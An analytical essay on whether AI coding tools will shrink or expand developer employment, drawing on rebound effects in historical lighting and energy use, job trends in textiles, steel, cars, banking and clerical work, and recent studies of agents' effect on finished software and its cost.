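Lighting is the best-documented case of a service that became thousands of times cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson compiled British prices and use since 1711 for light from candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, measured in lumen-hours (a lumen is a unit of light output). In 1800 the average person used about as much artificial light in a year as one wax candle, at about 13 lumens, gives in 85 hours. By 2000 the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when left on day and night all year.

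The first two columns of figures below are theirs, in year-2000 pounds. Multiplying them gives spending per person, and dividing that by average income gives the last column.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
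| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

During the nineteenth century the price of light fell by 97%, yet people spent seven times as much on it. In the twentieth century the price fell by another 99% and spending halved, although people became five times richer.

Higher incomes explain part of this history, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the responses to income and price separately. They did this for overlapping fifty-year periods (1715 to 1765, 1716 to 1766 and so on) and averaged the results for each year. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped to 0.9 in the 1900s and has stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 since 1930. So until about 1900, more efficient lamps increased the energy used for lighting. Since then they have reduced it, but only by about half as much as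 they would have if people had not used more light.

New users and new uses probably caused the peak. Gas lighting reached the growing middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene reached poorer households from the 1860s. Once light was good enough, people could work, study and socialise at night. By the middle of the twentieth century these activities were ordinary, and cheaper light changed less. Roy (2000) found a similar response among poor rural households in India in the 1990s, whose lighting rebound was 50% to 200%. A review of household lighting in richer countries found a rebound of only 5% to 20%.

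These estimates leave out some periods around 1850 to 1870 that gave implausible responses to income. The researchers also had too little data on the price of lamps, and they accept that their method may have produced some of the pattern. But the raw figures show a similar pattern. If a 1% fall in price and a 1% rise in income had each raised use by 1%, use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It grew more than 200-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth.

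Tsao and colleagues, using data from six continents, found instead that spending on light had stayed a constant share of national income for three centuries, which suggests that demand has not yet run into a limit. Part of the disagreement comes from the data, because Tsao and colleagues pooled many countries and periods while Fouquet and Pearson followed one country through time. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, reports that the response of demand to income has tended to follow the same path for other energy services in Britain, rising at first and falling once the country was rich.

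Even in Britain, it is hard to say whether demand weakened because people were richer or because light was already cheap, since both happened together. The difference matters for software because its buyers are mostly companies in rich countries, but many of the things they might want to automate may still be too expensive to automate.

### The same figures applied to developers

Suppose AI doubles the finished software a developer produces per hour, and demand for developers' work responds as demand for energy does. With no rebound, half the hours would disappear. At a rebound of 32%, the long-run figure for driving, hours would fall by 38%. Researchers usually estimate rebound for small changes, so this calculation treats the doubling as about 70 successive gains of 1%, each of which reduces hours by 0.68%. Simply taking 68% of the halving would understate the cut, at 34%.

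| Rebound | What the figure describes | Change in developer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Driving, short run | −46% |
| 32% | Driving, long run | −38% |
| 50% | Households, including what they do with the savings | −29% |
| 58% | Average of 21 general equilibrium studies | −25% |
| 100% | US economy, Bruns and colleagues | none |
| 170% | Lighting in Britain in the 1860s | +62% |

If each developer works the same hours as before, employment changes by the same percentages. The table's figures therefore range from a loss of almost half of all developer jobs to a hiring boom, depending on which energy service software resembles. There are several reasons to doubt that software closely resembles any of them.

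### How software differs from energy

Fuel is only part of the cost of driving, so a large fuel saving is a small cut in the total cost. If fuel is, for illustration, a quarter of the cost of each kilometre, a 10% fuel saving makes driving 2.5% cheaper. At the long-run rebound of 32%, people then drive 3.2% more, which is an elasticity of about 1.3 with respect to the full cost. If software buyers were equally responsive and developer pay was 60% of the cost of software, a small productivity gain would have a rebound of 77% instead of 32%. In the earlier example, where AI halves developer hours and the cost of software falls from 100 to 75, the rebound would be 44%.

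This adjustment is rough, because drivers who already own a car may ignore its purchase price when deciding whether to take a trip. Fuel is then a larger share of the cost they respond to, and the adjustment shrinks. But its direction is probably right. Developer pay is a larger share of the price of software than fuel is of the cost of driving, so the rebound for driving likely understates the rebound for software.

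In industry, much of the rebound comes from firms using energy in place of other inputs, rather than from selling more. Stern's formula gives a short-run rebound of 78% for a simple economy in which energy is 10% of costs and firms can replace other inputs with energy fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.7). About 70 points of that come from using energy in place of labour and machinery, and only 8 from higher output. This is consistent with a study of Britain in the DESNZ review, in which a 5% efficiency gain raised iron and steel output by only 0.67%. For software, the equivalent would be companies giving developers work that other staff or suppliers do now. That may happen, but the tools that make developers cheaper can also replace developers.

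When a household spends its fuel savings on a meal out, the restaurant uses energy to cook it, which offsets some of the energy saved. Very little of the price of that meal pays for a developer's time, so this indirect rebound should be much smaller for developers than for energy. The estimates for households and whole economies include indirect rebound, which makes them a poor guide for developers. The estimates for driving are a closer match because they cover only direct rebound.

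Users' time can limit the rebound. Cheaper fuel does not make a journey any quicker. To cancel the whole saving, the driver in the first worked example would have to go from 10,000 to 12,500 kilometres a year, which means another 50 hours at the wheel at 50 kilometres an hour. Heating has a similar limit, because few people want their homes much hotter than comfortable. Software that checks invoices or moves data between systems can run without anyone watching, so its use could grow much further. Users' time does limit the use of programs that need a person's attention, such as phone apps. This may be why Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no more use of them.

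According to DESNZ, a rebound is more likely for steel than for cement. If builders learn to use less cement per building, British cement makers can't readily sell the rest elsewhere, because almost all their customers are in construction. Steelmakers can look for buyers in other industries or abroad. Software is closer to steel, since nearly every kind of organisation uses it. The evidence on lighting suggests that demand responds most strongly while a product is reaching new users and making new activities possible, but it gives no way of telling in advance when that stage will end.

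The rebound in driving more than doubles between the short and the long run. If developers' productivity doubled overnight and buyers adjusted like drivers, developer hours would fall from 100 to 54 and later recover to 62. Many of the people who lost their jobs would probably have left the profession by then. The lighting boom took even longer. In Britain, the cost of pipes kept many households from using gas until companies introduced coin meters in the 1890s. Electric light became cheaper than gas there only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the first bulbs. Customers can adopt software much faster, but AI tools are also improving quickly. If productivity keeps rising faster than buyers can plan and pay for new projects, the rebound that developers experience will stay close to the short-run figure.

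Even the most efficient lamp uses electricity for as long as it is on, but a shopkeeper can get a program from an AI agent without hiring a developer. Demand for software could therefore grow as fast as demand for light did in the 1860s while developers' hours fell, and no energy study measures that possibility.

### What energy research can offer

The method is the most useful thing to borrow from this research. A study of software rebound should separate the effect of cheaper production from other causes of growth, as Fouquet and Pearson tried to do with income, and it should state its period and boundary, as Sorrell advised. Disagreements over economy-wide rebound show that a large model does not replace good data. Turner (2009) used one model of the UK and got results ranging from negative rebound to more than 100% by changing only its assumptions.

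Energy studies find that people in rich countries usually respond to savings on a familiar service by using more of it, which offsets part of the saving but not all. The strongest cases of rebound above 100% involve people who had little of the service before, or regions that took export sales from other regions. Without data on software, it would be reasonable to start by expecting new demand to restore some of the lost developer hours, and to ask for specific evidence before predicting that it will restore all of them.

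That assumption should carry little weight once there are data on software itself. Developer pay's larger share of software costs and the many possible new uses for software suggest a higher rebound than for driving, while AI's ability to do the extra work suggests a lower one. The energy evidence does not show which of these effects is larger, so it cannot provide a rebound figure for software.

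## Did jobs grow or shrink when other industries became more productive?

Employment records from other industries are a closer comparison for programmers than data on fuel use, and they show that jobs can grow or shrink as productivity rises. American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants hired more people for decades as output per worker rose, then cut jobs while productivity kept rising. Bank teller jobs followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. Bookkeeping clerks became fewer but better paid, and farming's share of the workforce shrank. Much of the difference seems to come from how much more of a product people wanted when it got cheaper.

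### Cotton, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers. By 2011 they employed 16,000. Employment at steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen (2019) cites these losses in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, but finds that over a longer period, textiles, steel and cars all spent more decades adding jobs than losing them.

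Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* combines censuses, trade yearbooks and government surveys to cover up to two centuries. It measures output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks, then divides by hours worked to get productivity. The 1820 cloth figure includes 9.6 million yards that families wove at home. The paper doesn't adjust for quality, so a car from 2007 counts the same as one from 1910.

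Output per hour in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed many more workers. In the late twentieth century, productivity in cotton and steel was still growing at a similar rate, but employment fell. The speed of technical progress therefore cannot explain why jobs grew in one period and declined in the other.

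### Why demand stops responding

Bessen attributes the reversal to satiated demand. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, so when cloth got cheaper, people bought a second. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and although they also used cloth for curtains and upholstery, further price cuts added little demand.

His model builds on Dupuit's point about the uses of stone. It ranks a product's uses by value, and people buy for each use that is worth more than the price. Suppose a town has 100 possible uses for a roll of cloth, the least valuable worth 1, the next worth 2, and so on up to 100. Weavers earn 10 an hour, and their wages are the only cost. As looms improve, the price falls:

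| Price of a roll | Hours to make one | Rolls sold | Total hours of weaving | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 20 | 160 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 0.1 |

Every time the price drops by 1, the mills sell one more roll. At a price of 80, that drop is a 1.25% cut and raises sales by 5%. At a price of 20, it is a 5% cut and raises sales by 1.25%. The weavers gain work until the price falls to 50 and lose it after that, although the looms improve throughout and buyers value cloth the same as before.

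Bessen proves that for several common distributions of the values, including the bell curve, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. As prices fall, an industry that starts above that price will gain jobs and later lose them, but one that starts below it will only lose them.

He then fitted a curve of this kind to consumption per person in each industry and used it to calculate the price elasticity at the beginning and end of the data.

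| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Average productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% a year |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% a year |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% a year |

If labour were the only cost, a 1% gain in productivity would have raised cotton employment by about 1.1% in 1810 but cut it by almost 1% in 1995. The early rebound figures, from 213% to 677%, are well above nearly all those in the energy literature.

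### How far to trust the estimates

Bessen calls these elasticities "very rough". His curves explain at least 98% of the variation in consumption in each industry. This is weaker support than it sounds because consumption and productivity both rose for most of the record, and a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers can follow such a series even if something else caused part of the rise.

Rising incomes are the most obvious other explanation for the growth in consumption. Bessen's main equation explains consumption by output per hour alone. Under his pricing rule for cloth, output per hour determines how much cloth an hour's wage buys. That amount rises when cloth gets cheaper or wages go up, and the equation treats the two as equivalent.

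He argues that prices mattered far more than incomes, because output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while income per person rose only thirtyfold. This comparison is misleading because, by his own pricing rule, cloth became only about 27 times cheaper relative to other goods (800 divided by 30) if wages rose about as much as income. That fall in price is no larger than the rise in income. He tested whether prices and incomes affected demand differently and found no significant difference, but the margins of error for cotton and cars are too wide to rule out a large one. AI may make software much cheaper without making its buyers much richer, so the early elasticities could overstate how much more software they would buy.

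Trade makes the later job losses harder to interpret. Bessen's data on cloth consumption leave out the foreign cloth in clothes that Americans buy from abroad. He therefore stopped estimating demand for textiles after 1995 and for steel after 1982, when imports of clothing and machinery became too large. The 2011 job counts come after both periods, so satiation cannot explain the whole drop to 16,000 textile workers. However, Bessen cites earlier research that found most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s came from technology and changing demand.

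Some of the early car jobs also replaced jobs in other trades. American output of carriages and similar vehicles fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people switched to cars. The rise in car jobs therefore overstates the gain to workers as a whole, and some carriage makers must have ended up worse off.

Evidence from newer data is mixed. Bessen compared computer use with growth in hours worked across American industries between 1984 and 2007. In the simplest comparison, computer use was associated with faster growth in hours outside manufacturing and slower growth within it, as one would expect if demand for manufactured goods were closer to saturation. When he compared each industry only with itself over time, both effects were negative. With a third method, both were positive, though the effect in manufacturing was close to zero. Results from studies of industrial robots are also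 mixed. Of those Bessen lists, one found that firms adopting robots hire more people, two found no effect on employment and one found losses.

### Bank tellers before and after mobile banking

American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over much of what tellers did, yet the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell other services.

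His figures allow a rough estimate of the rebound. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Without new branches, the machines would have cut teller jobs from 2,000 to 1,300 for every 100 branches at the start. With 143 branches, there were about 1,860 jobs, so the new branches restored 560 of the 700 lost jobs, a rebound of 80%. Even in the best-known example of automation sparing jobs, urban branches ended up with slightly fewer tellers. Growth elsewhere presumably kept up the national total.

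Some of the new bank branches would have opened without cash machines. A 1994 law let banks open branches across state lines, and branch networks then grew steadily until the 2007–2009 recession, according to the Richmond Fed (2024). The rebound caused by cash machines was therefore below 80%.

Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, report that the number of bank branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and had fallen by 12% by 2020. They link the closures to bank mergers and weak banks as well as to technology. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers 2001 to 2023, found both more openings and more closures in areas where customers were financially sophisticated and used digital banking. It also found that the pandemic sped up closures.

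Teller jobs declined along with bank branches. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and that job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% decline by 2035. The bureau expects fewer branches, and fewer tellers in each because newer machines can issue cards and one teller can serve several locations by video.

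The essayist David Oks concludes that "it is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Cash machines did part of the teller's job in branches that still needed tellers, but phones let customers bank without a branch. In 2004, the effect of computers on tellers would have seemed harmless. For programmers, the equivalent of the phone would be an AI agent that lets a shopkeeper do without a developer.

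### Clerks and accountants

Accounting software is a less encouraging comparison. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same years, the number of stock and inventory clerks, whose work was just as open to computerisation, rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

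Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to which tasks computers took over. Software handled accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them the difficult cases. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid better. In inventory work, scanners and software took over the calculations and pricing that had required training, leaving counting and stocking, which most people can do. More people entered the job and pay fell. Across 303 occupations, they found that pay tended to rise and employment to fall where automation removed the easier tasks, and the reverse where it removed the harder ones.

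Satiation could also explain the shrinking number of clerks, if companies needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative, but their model cannot test it because it assumes that demand for each occupation's work is elastic. The rise in pay fits their account better, since a fall in demand alone should have lowered pay. However, average pay also rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave.

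Accountants are usually cited as the counterexample to the clerks' job losses. Fortune says that Excel expanded accounting departments. If so, the extra demand went largely to people with more training, and clerks who lost their jobs benefited only if they became accountants. Cheaper code might likewise benefit system designers or security specialists rather than the programmers who used to write the routine parts.

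A similar division may be opening among accountants themselves under generative AI. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* (2025) reports Stanford research that found falling employment for young workers in exposed fields such as accounting, but growing employment for older, experienced workers. The article attributes this to AI having absorbed knowledge that people can write down, but not the judgement that comes with practice. This is thin evidence for a long-run effect, since it covers only a few years and employers had other reasons to hire fewer beginners. It does fit the finding for clerks that the effect on jobs depends on which part of the work the machine takes over.

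### Farms

American farmers' output per hour in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3% to 2.6% a year from the 1840s and 1850s to the first decade of the twentieth century, according to research that Bessen cites. At that rate, an hour of farm work becomes three to four times as productive in half a century. The growth was only a little slower than the 3% a year he estimates for cotton mills, yet farming's share of American workers fell while employment in textiles and steel rose sharply. Farming could still add workers as the country grew, so its falling share does not by itself show that farm jobs disappeared.

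A family that can afford three times as much bread does not eat three times as much. The German statistician Ernst Engel observed in 1857 that households spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, and economists later extended his finding to other necessities. This pattern can't be used to predict which industries will lose jobs, because cloth was also considered a necessity, and Americans bought a hundred times more of it over the 19th century. Whether demand is close to its limit depends on how well supplied people already are, not on what kind of good it is.

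### What separated growth from decline

Unmet demand explains the largest differences. Most people in 1810 had too few clothes, whereas most people in 1995 had enough. But economists inferred the unmet demand afterwards, from the growth in sales. In Bessen's model, an industry stops gaining jobs and starts losing them at a certain price, but the model can't identify that price in advance. His sample also favours industries that gained jobs. He describes textiles, steel and cars as leading industries, and an industry becomes one by growing fast. Researchers are unlikely to assemble a century of data on a trade that cheap machinery shrank straight away.

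Jobs can increase even when machines take over most of the work, as long as people still do some of it. During the nineteenth century, power looms took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet factory weaving jobs increased. With only 2% of the labour left in each yard, cloth output had to rise fiftyfold to keep total weaving hours the same. Demand in 1810 had room to grow that much, partly because the population was growing. If machines take over the last 2% as well, more demand for cloth creates no work for weavers.

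Bessen argues that machines rarely replace workers entirely. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. He excludes telegraph operators from that count because he attributes their disappearance to obsolescence. The distinction would not have helped a telegraph operator looking for work, or a teller whose branch had closed. Counting both kinds of loss makes technology look more dangerous to individual occupations than one in 271 suggests.

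In 2019, Bessen expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most occupations over the next ten or twenty years, and he limited his argument to that period. After that, he thought, markets might become saturated and AI might completely replace many more occupations. Coding agents bring complete replacement closer for developers than he expected.

It also mattered whether workers could move to the remaining tasks. Tellers took up selling with little extra training. When desktop publishing arrived, there were fewer jobs for typographers and more for graphic designers, but someone who set type could not necessarily design. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that basic coding is a routine chore for a senior engineer but the skill that got a junior hired. Automating it can therefore help the senior and hurt the junior.

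### How long the gains took

Even where jobs grew, the people who lost their old work often did not benefit. Autor and Thompson write that factories quickly wiped out handloom weavers' jobs after 1815, and that working-class living standards took about five decades from the start of industrialisation to begin rising. They add that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became computer programmers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) similarly use the cotton workers of the early Industrial Revolution to argue that long-run averages hide how hard workers had to struggle for a share of the gains.

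Bessen agrees about the delay, though he is more optimistic about the outcome. He writes that factory wages did not rise for decades, until employers and schools had standardised the necessary skills, and then rose sharply. Weavers who could run several looms at once became especially valuable. He sees the same problem among graphic designers, whose work moved from print to websites and then to phones faster than schools could adapt. The top tenth taught themselves the new skills and earned well, while the median designer's pay had not grown in thirty years.

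Demand for cotton cloth grew faster than the mills' productivity for most of a century, and bank tellers had perhaps thirty years between the first cash machines and the peak in the number of branches. Even if cheaper software eventually creates as much work as cheaper cloth did, the developers who lose their jobs first may lack the skills for it.

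## How much has AI cut the cost of finished software?

AI does not yet seem to have made software much cheaper, as better looms did with cloth when they created weaving jobs. For a typical company that uses coding agents, a unit of finished software probably costs about 5% less than it would without them, though the evidence is consistent with anything from no saving to about 12%. Developers write code much faster with AI, but most of that gain is lost before the software is in use, and AI fees offset part of what remains. Researchers have barely measured whether buyers now pay less.

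### Speed on a coding task

Studies of how fast developers work with AI have covered very different tools, from code suggestions in 2022 to agents in 2026.

| Who took part | Tools | Period | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, suggestions only | around 2022 | 26% more tasks completed |
| 16 experienced open-source developers | Tools of early 2025 | February to June 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
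| 57 open-source developers | Newer tools, including the agents Claude Code and Codex | from August 2025 | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, with wide margins of error |
| More than 100,000 developers on GitHub | Suggestions, then agents | 2022 to December 2025 | 180% more commits (saved code changes) |
| Engineers at Microsoft | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents | January to April 2026 | 24% more pull requests merged |

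Cui and co-authors ran the three-company experiments, which *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises. Junior developers gained most, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The tool in the experiments only completed code as a developer typed, so the 26% figure is a poor guide to the effect of agents.

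The research organisation METR ran both trials with open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that developers in the first trial expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but it slowed them down by 19%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second trial AI cut time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, AI cut time per task by 4%, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

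The second trial probably understates how much AI helps, because the developers who gain most from it were less likely to take part. Some stayed out because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker and colleagues think developers were faster with AI by early 2026, but call their data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

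*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) has more recent data, from Microsoft. It estimates that engineers who were using an agent in early January merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without it, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. The estimate of what the engineers would have merged without an agent is based on colleagues who never used one. The gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is what agents added to older AI tools.

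The engineers chose whether to use an agent, which could bias the comparison. When the researchers analyzed the data as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no gain, so adopters were probably not already improving faster than non-adopters. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

Demirer and colleagues found a much larger gain, 180%, partly because they averaged percentage gains across many people who write little public code. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Some of the increase may not come from AI, since developers who took up Docker, a tool without AI, still made 23% more commits months later, perhaps because people try new tools when they are about to be busy.

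Every result in the table predates the agents of late 2026. On a METR benchmark, the length of task that a model completes half the time rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Use has also changed quickly. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for OpenAI, found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

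### From written code to finished software

Writing code faster makes software cheaper only if developers also finish more of it, and company announcements rarely show whether they do. Google's chief executive has said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, points out that such figures measure how widely people use AI, not what it achieves.

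The best data on finished work come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The August version uses records from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. They cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet done so. If code output rose by 35% at the first group and 10% at the second, the estimated effect of the tools would be roughly 25%.

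The comparison is valid only if both groups would have grown at similar rates without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when a firm adopts AI depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take.

Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

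Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed items in Jira, a program companies use to plan and track projects. They counted "issues", which are single pieces of work treated as complete once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole projects or features. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted assistants or agents. For agents, the margin of error excludes a rise of more than 12%, so at most about two-fifths of the 30% gain in code turned into finished software.

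Counting issues would miss a change in their size, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average. Their estimates cover whole firms, including developers who rarely use the tools, so the gain for frequent users is probably larger. Staffing did not change significantly, so output per developer changed about as much as total output.

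The newest figures are somewhat better. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a revision of the paper dated 14 November, which covers 655 firms and uses data up to August 2026. Firms that adopted agents now produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests, and completed 13.7% more issues, though Chen and Stratton describe this last result as borderline. Assistants still had essentially no effect on completed issues. The 13.7% is just above the ceiling of the August version, perhaps because agents had improved, although the set of firms had also changed. Roughly a third of the extra code now seems to become finished work.

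Demirer and colleagues found an even steeper drop on GitHub, where all generations of tools together raised commits by 180% but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Pull requests, the step in between, rose by 11% with code suggestions and by 65% with agents that work alongside the developer. The 30% figure is shaky because most developers in the sample had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool and so dropped out of the calculation. It also measures releases per person, not per hour, so it would include any increase from people working more. In a later version of the study covering more than 500,000 developers, commits rose by 240% but releases by the same 30%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI.

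Some of the missing output may be work that nobody counted. In its account of an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish suggests that developers spend the time they save on extra testing or tidying up old code, and that cautious companies use AI to work through lists of minor bugs instead of building new features. This work is valuable, but it improves software maintenance without making software cheaper to produce.

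### Why code waits for review

A colleague usually reviews new code before it goes into use and may ask for changes. Chen and Stratton attribute most of the lost gain from agents to this step. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of pull requests needed changes, and reviewers wrote more comments. In the November figures, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Code waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took nearly 60% longer.

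Firms responded by moving labour from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on writing fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. A team that used to spend 30 hours a week writing and 10 reviewing would save about 7 hours of writing and add about 4 of reviewing, so it would keep less than half of the time AI freed. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem quickly, because people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews and newcomers would have to learn it first.

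*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers in the US and Europe, 45% of whom also called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. But Farrag cites separate data on more than 10,000 developers. Their merged pull requests rose by 98% and their review times by 91%, while their organisations delivered no more than before.

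Review does not slow down everywhere. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers on 103 software projects before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Company rules may explain why review slowed at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. One engineer told them that, after AI-written code caused outages, the employer began requiring a senior colleague's approval for all such code. Companies could therefore remove part of the delay by relaxing such rules, at some risk.

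How far costs fall in future depends heavily on how fast review becomes. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of software output up to 2031, output rises by 58% and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Speeding up review that much would probably require AI to do much of the reviewing, which would also change how much work is left for developers.

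### AI fees and repairs

AI lowers the cost of finished software only if the supplier's fees, as a percentage of developer pay, are smaller than the percentage gain in finished software per developer. If a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year and completes 13.7% more work with an agent, fees of $27,400 a year, or about $2,300 a month, would cancel the saving.

A subscription of $100 a month would use up very little of that. Many companies, though, pay for agents by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, so the bill depends on how much work the agents do. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year this way. They cite a Fortune report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Fortune calculated that, at $5 per million tokens, the heaviest user alone could have cost the company over $1.4 million. At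 that price, all 60 trillion would cost $300 million, or several thousand dollars for each of Meta's tens of thousands of employees. The real bill was probably far lower, because suppliers charge less for text that a model has already processed, but heavy use could still use up a saving of 14%.

The calculation needs no separate entry for time spent checking code, because completed issues per developer already reflect everyone's hours, including reviewers'. Repairs after release are harder to account for. A bug fix also counts as an issue, so a tool that created more bugs could make output look higher. In the November data, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff notes that bug reports are very different from a count of outages, which the study does not include.

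Older evidence on quality is mixed. Farrag cites a 2024 industry report in which a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, and a GitHub trial in which Copilot made code slightly easier to read and more reliable. Both concern tools that predate the current agents. Awan found that developers who worked with agents tested their code somewhat more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. None of this evidence is strong enough to justify changing the cost estimate for repairs.

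### What buyers pay

Chen and Stratton, Demirer and colleagues, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues all measured what developers produce, not what customers pay. For software that a company buys rather than writes itself, any estimate of how much of any cost saving is passed on in lower prices is therefore still close to a guess.

Lower prices should appear first in contract programming, where clients pay for each project and can ask several suppliers for quotes. This is a large part of the profession, as about 40% of American coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that includes many contractors. Contractors' hourly rates are the easiest figure to find, but they are a poor guide to what projects cost. If AI lets a contractor finish a 100-hour job in 88 hours at an unchanged rate of $100 an hour, the client pays $8,800 instead of $10,000. The project could still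 be cheaper even if the rate rose slightly. If the contractor had instead quoted a fixed price of $10,000, the contractor would keep the $1,200 saving.

If AI has cut the cost of a project by about 5%, ordinary pay rises could hide the whole effect on prices within a year or two. The lack of visible price cuts is therefore weak evidence that suppliers are keeping the savings.

### The fall in cost and the break-even elasticity

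The table converts the gains in finished software into costs. As in the 100-to-75 example, software originally costs 100, of which 60 is developer pay, and the other 40 stays the same. AI fees are assumed to be 5% of developer pay, or $10,000 a year for the developer above. The last column assumes buyers get the whole saving.

| Source of the gain | Finished software per developer | Developer hours per unit | Cost per unit | Break-even elasticity |
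|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed issues, August ceiling | +12% | −11% | −4% | 3.0 |
| Completed issues, November estimate | +14% | −12% | −5% | 2.7 |
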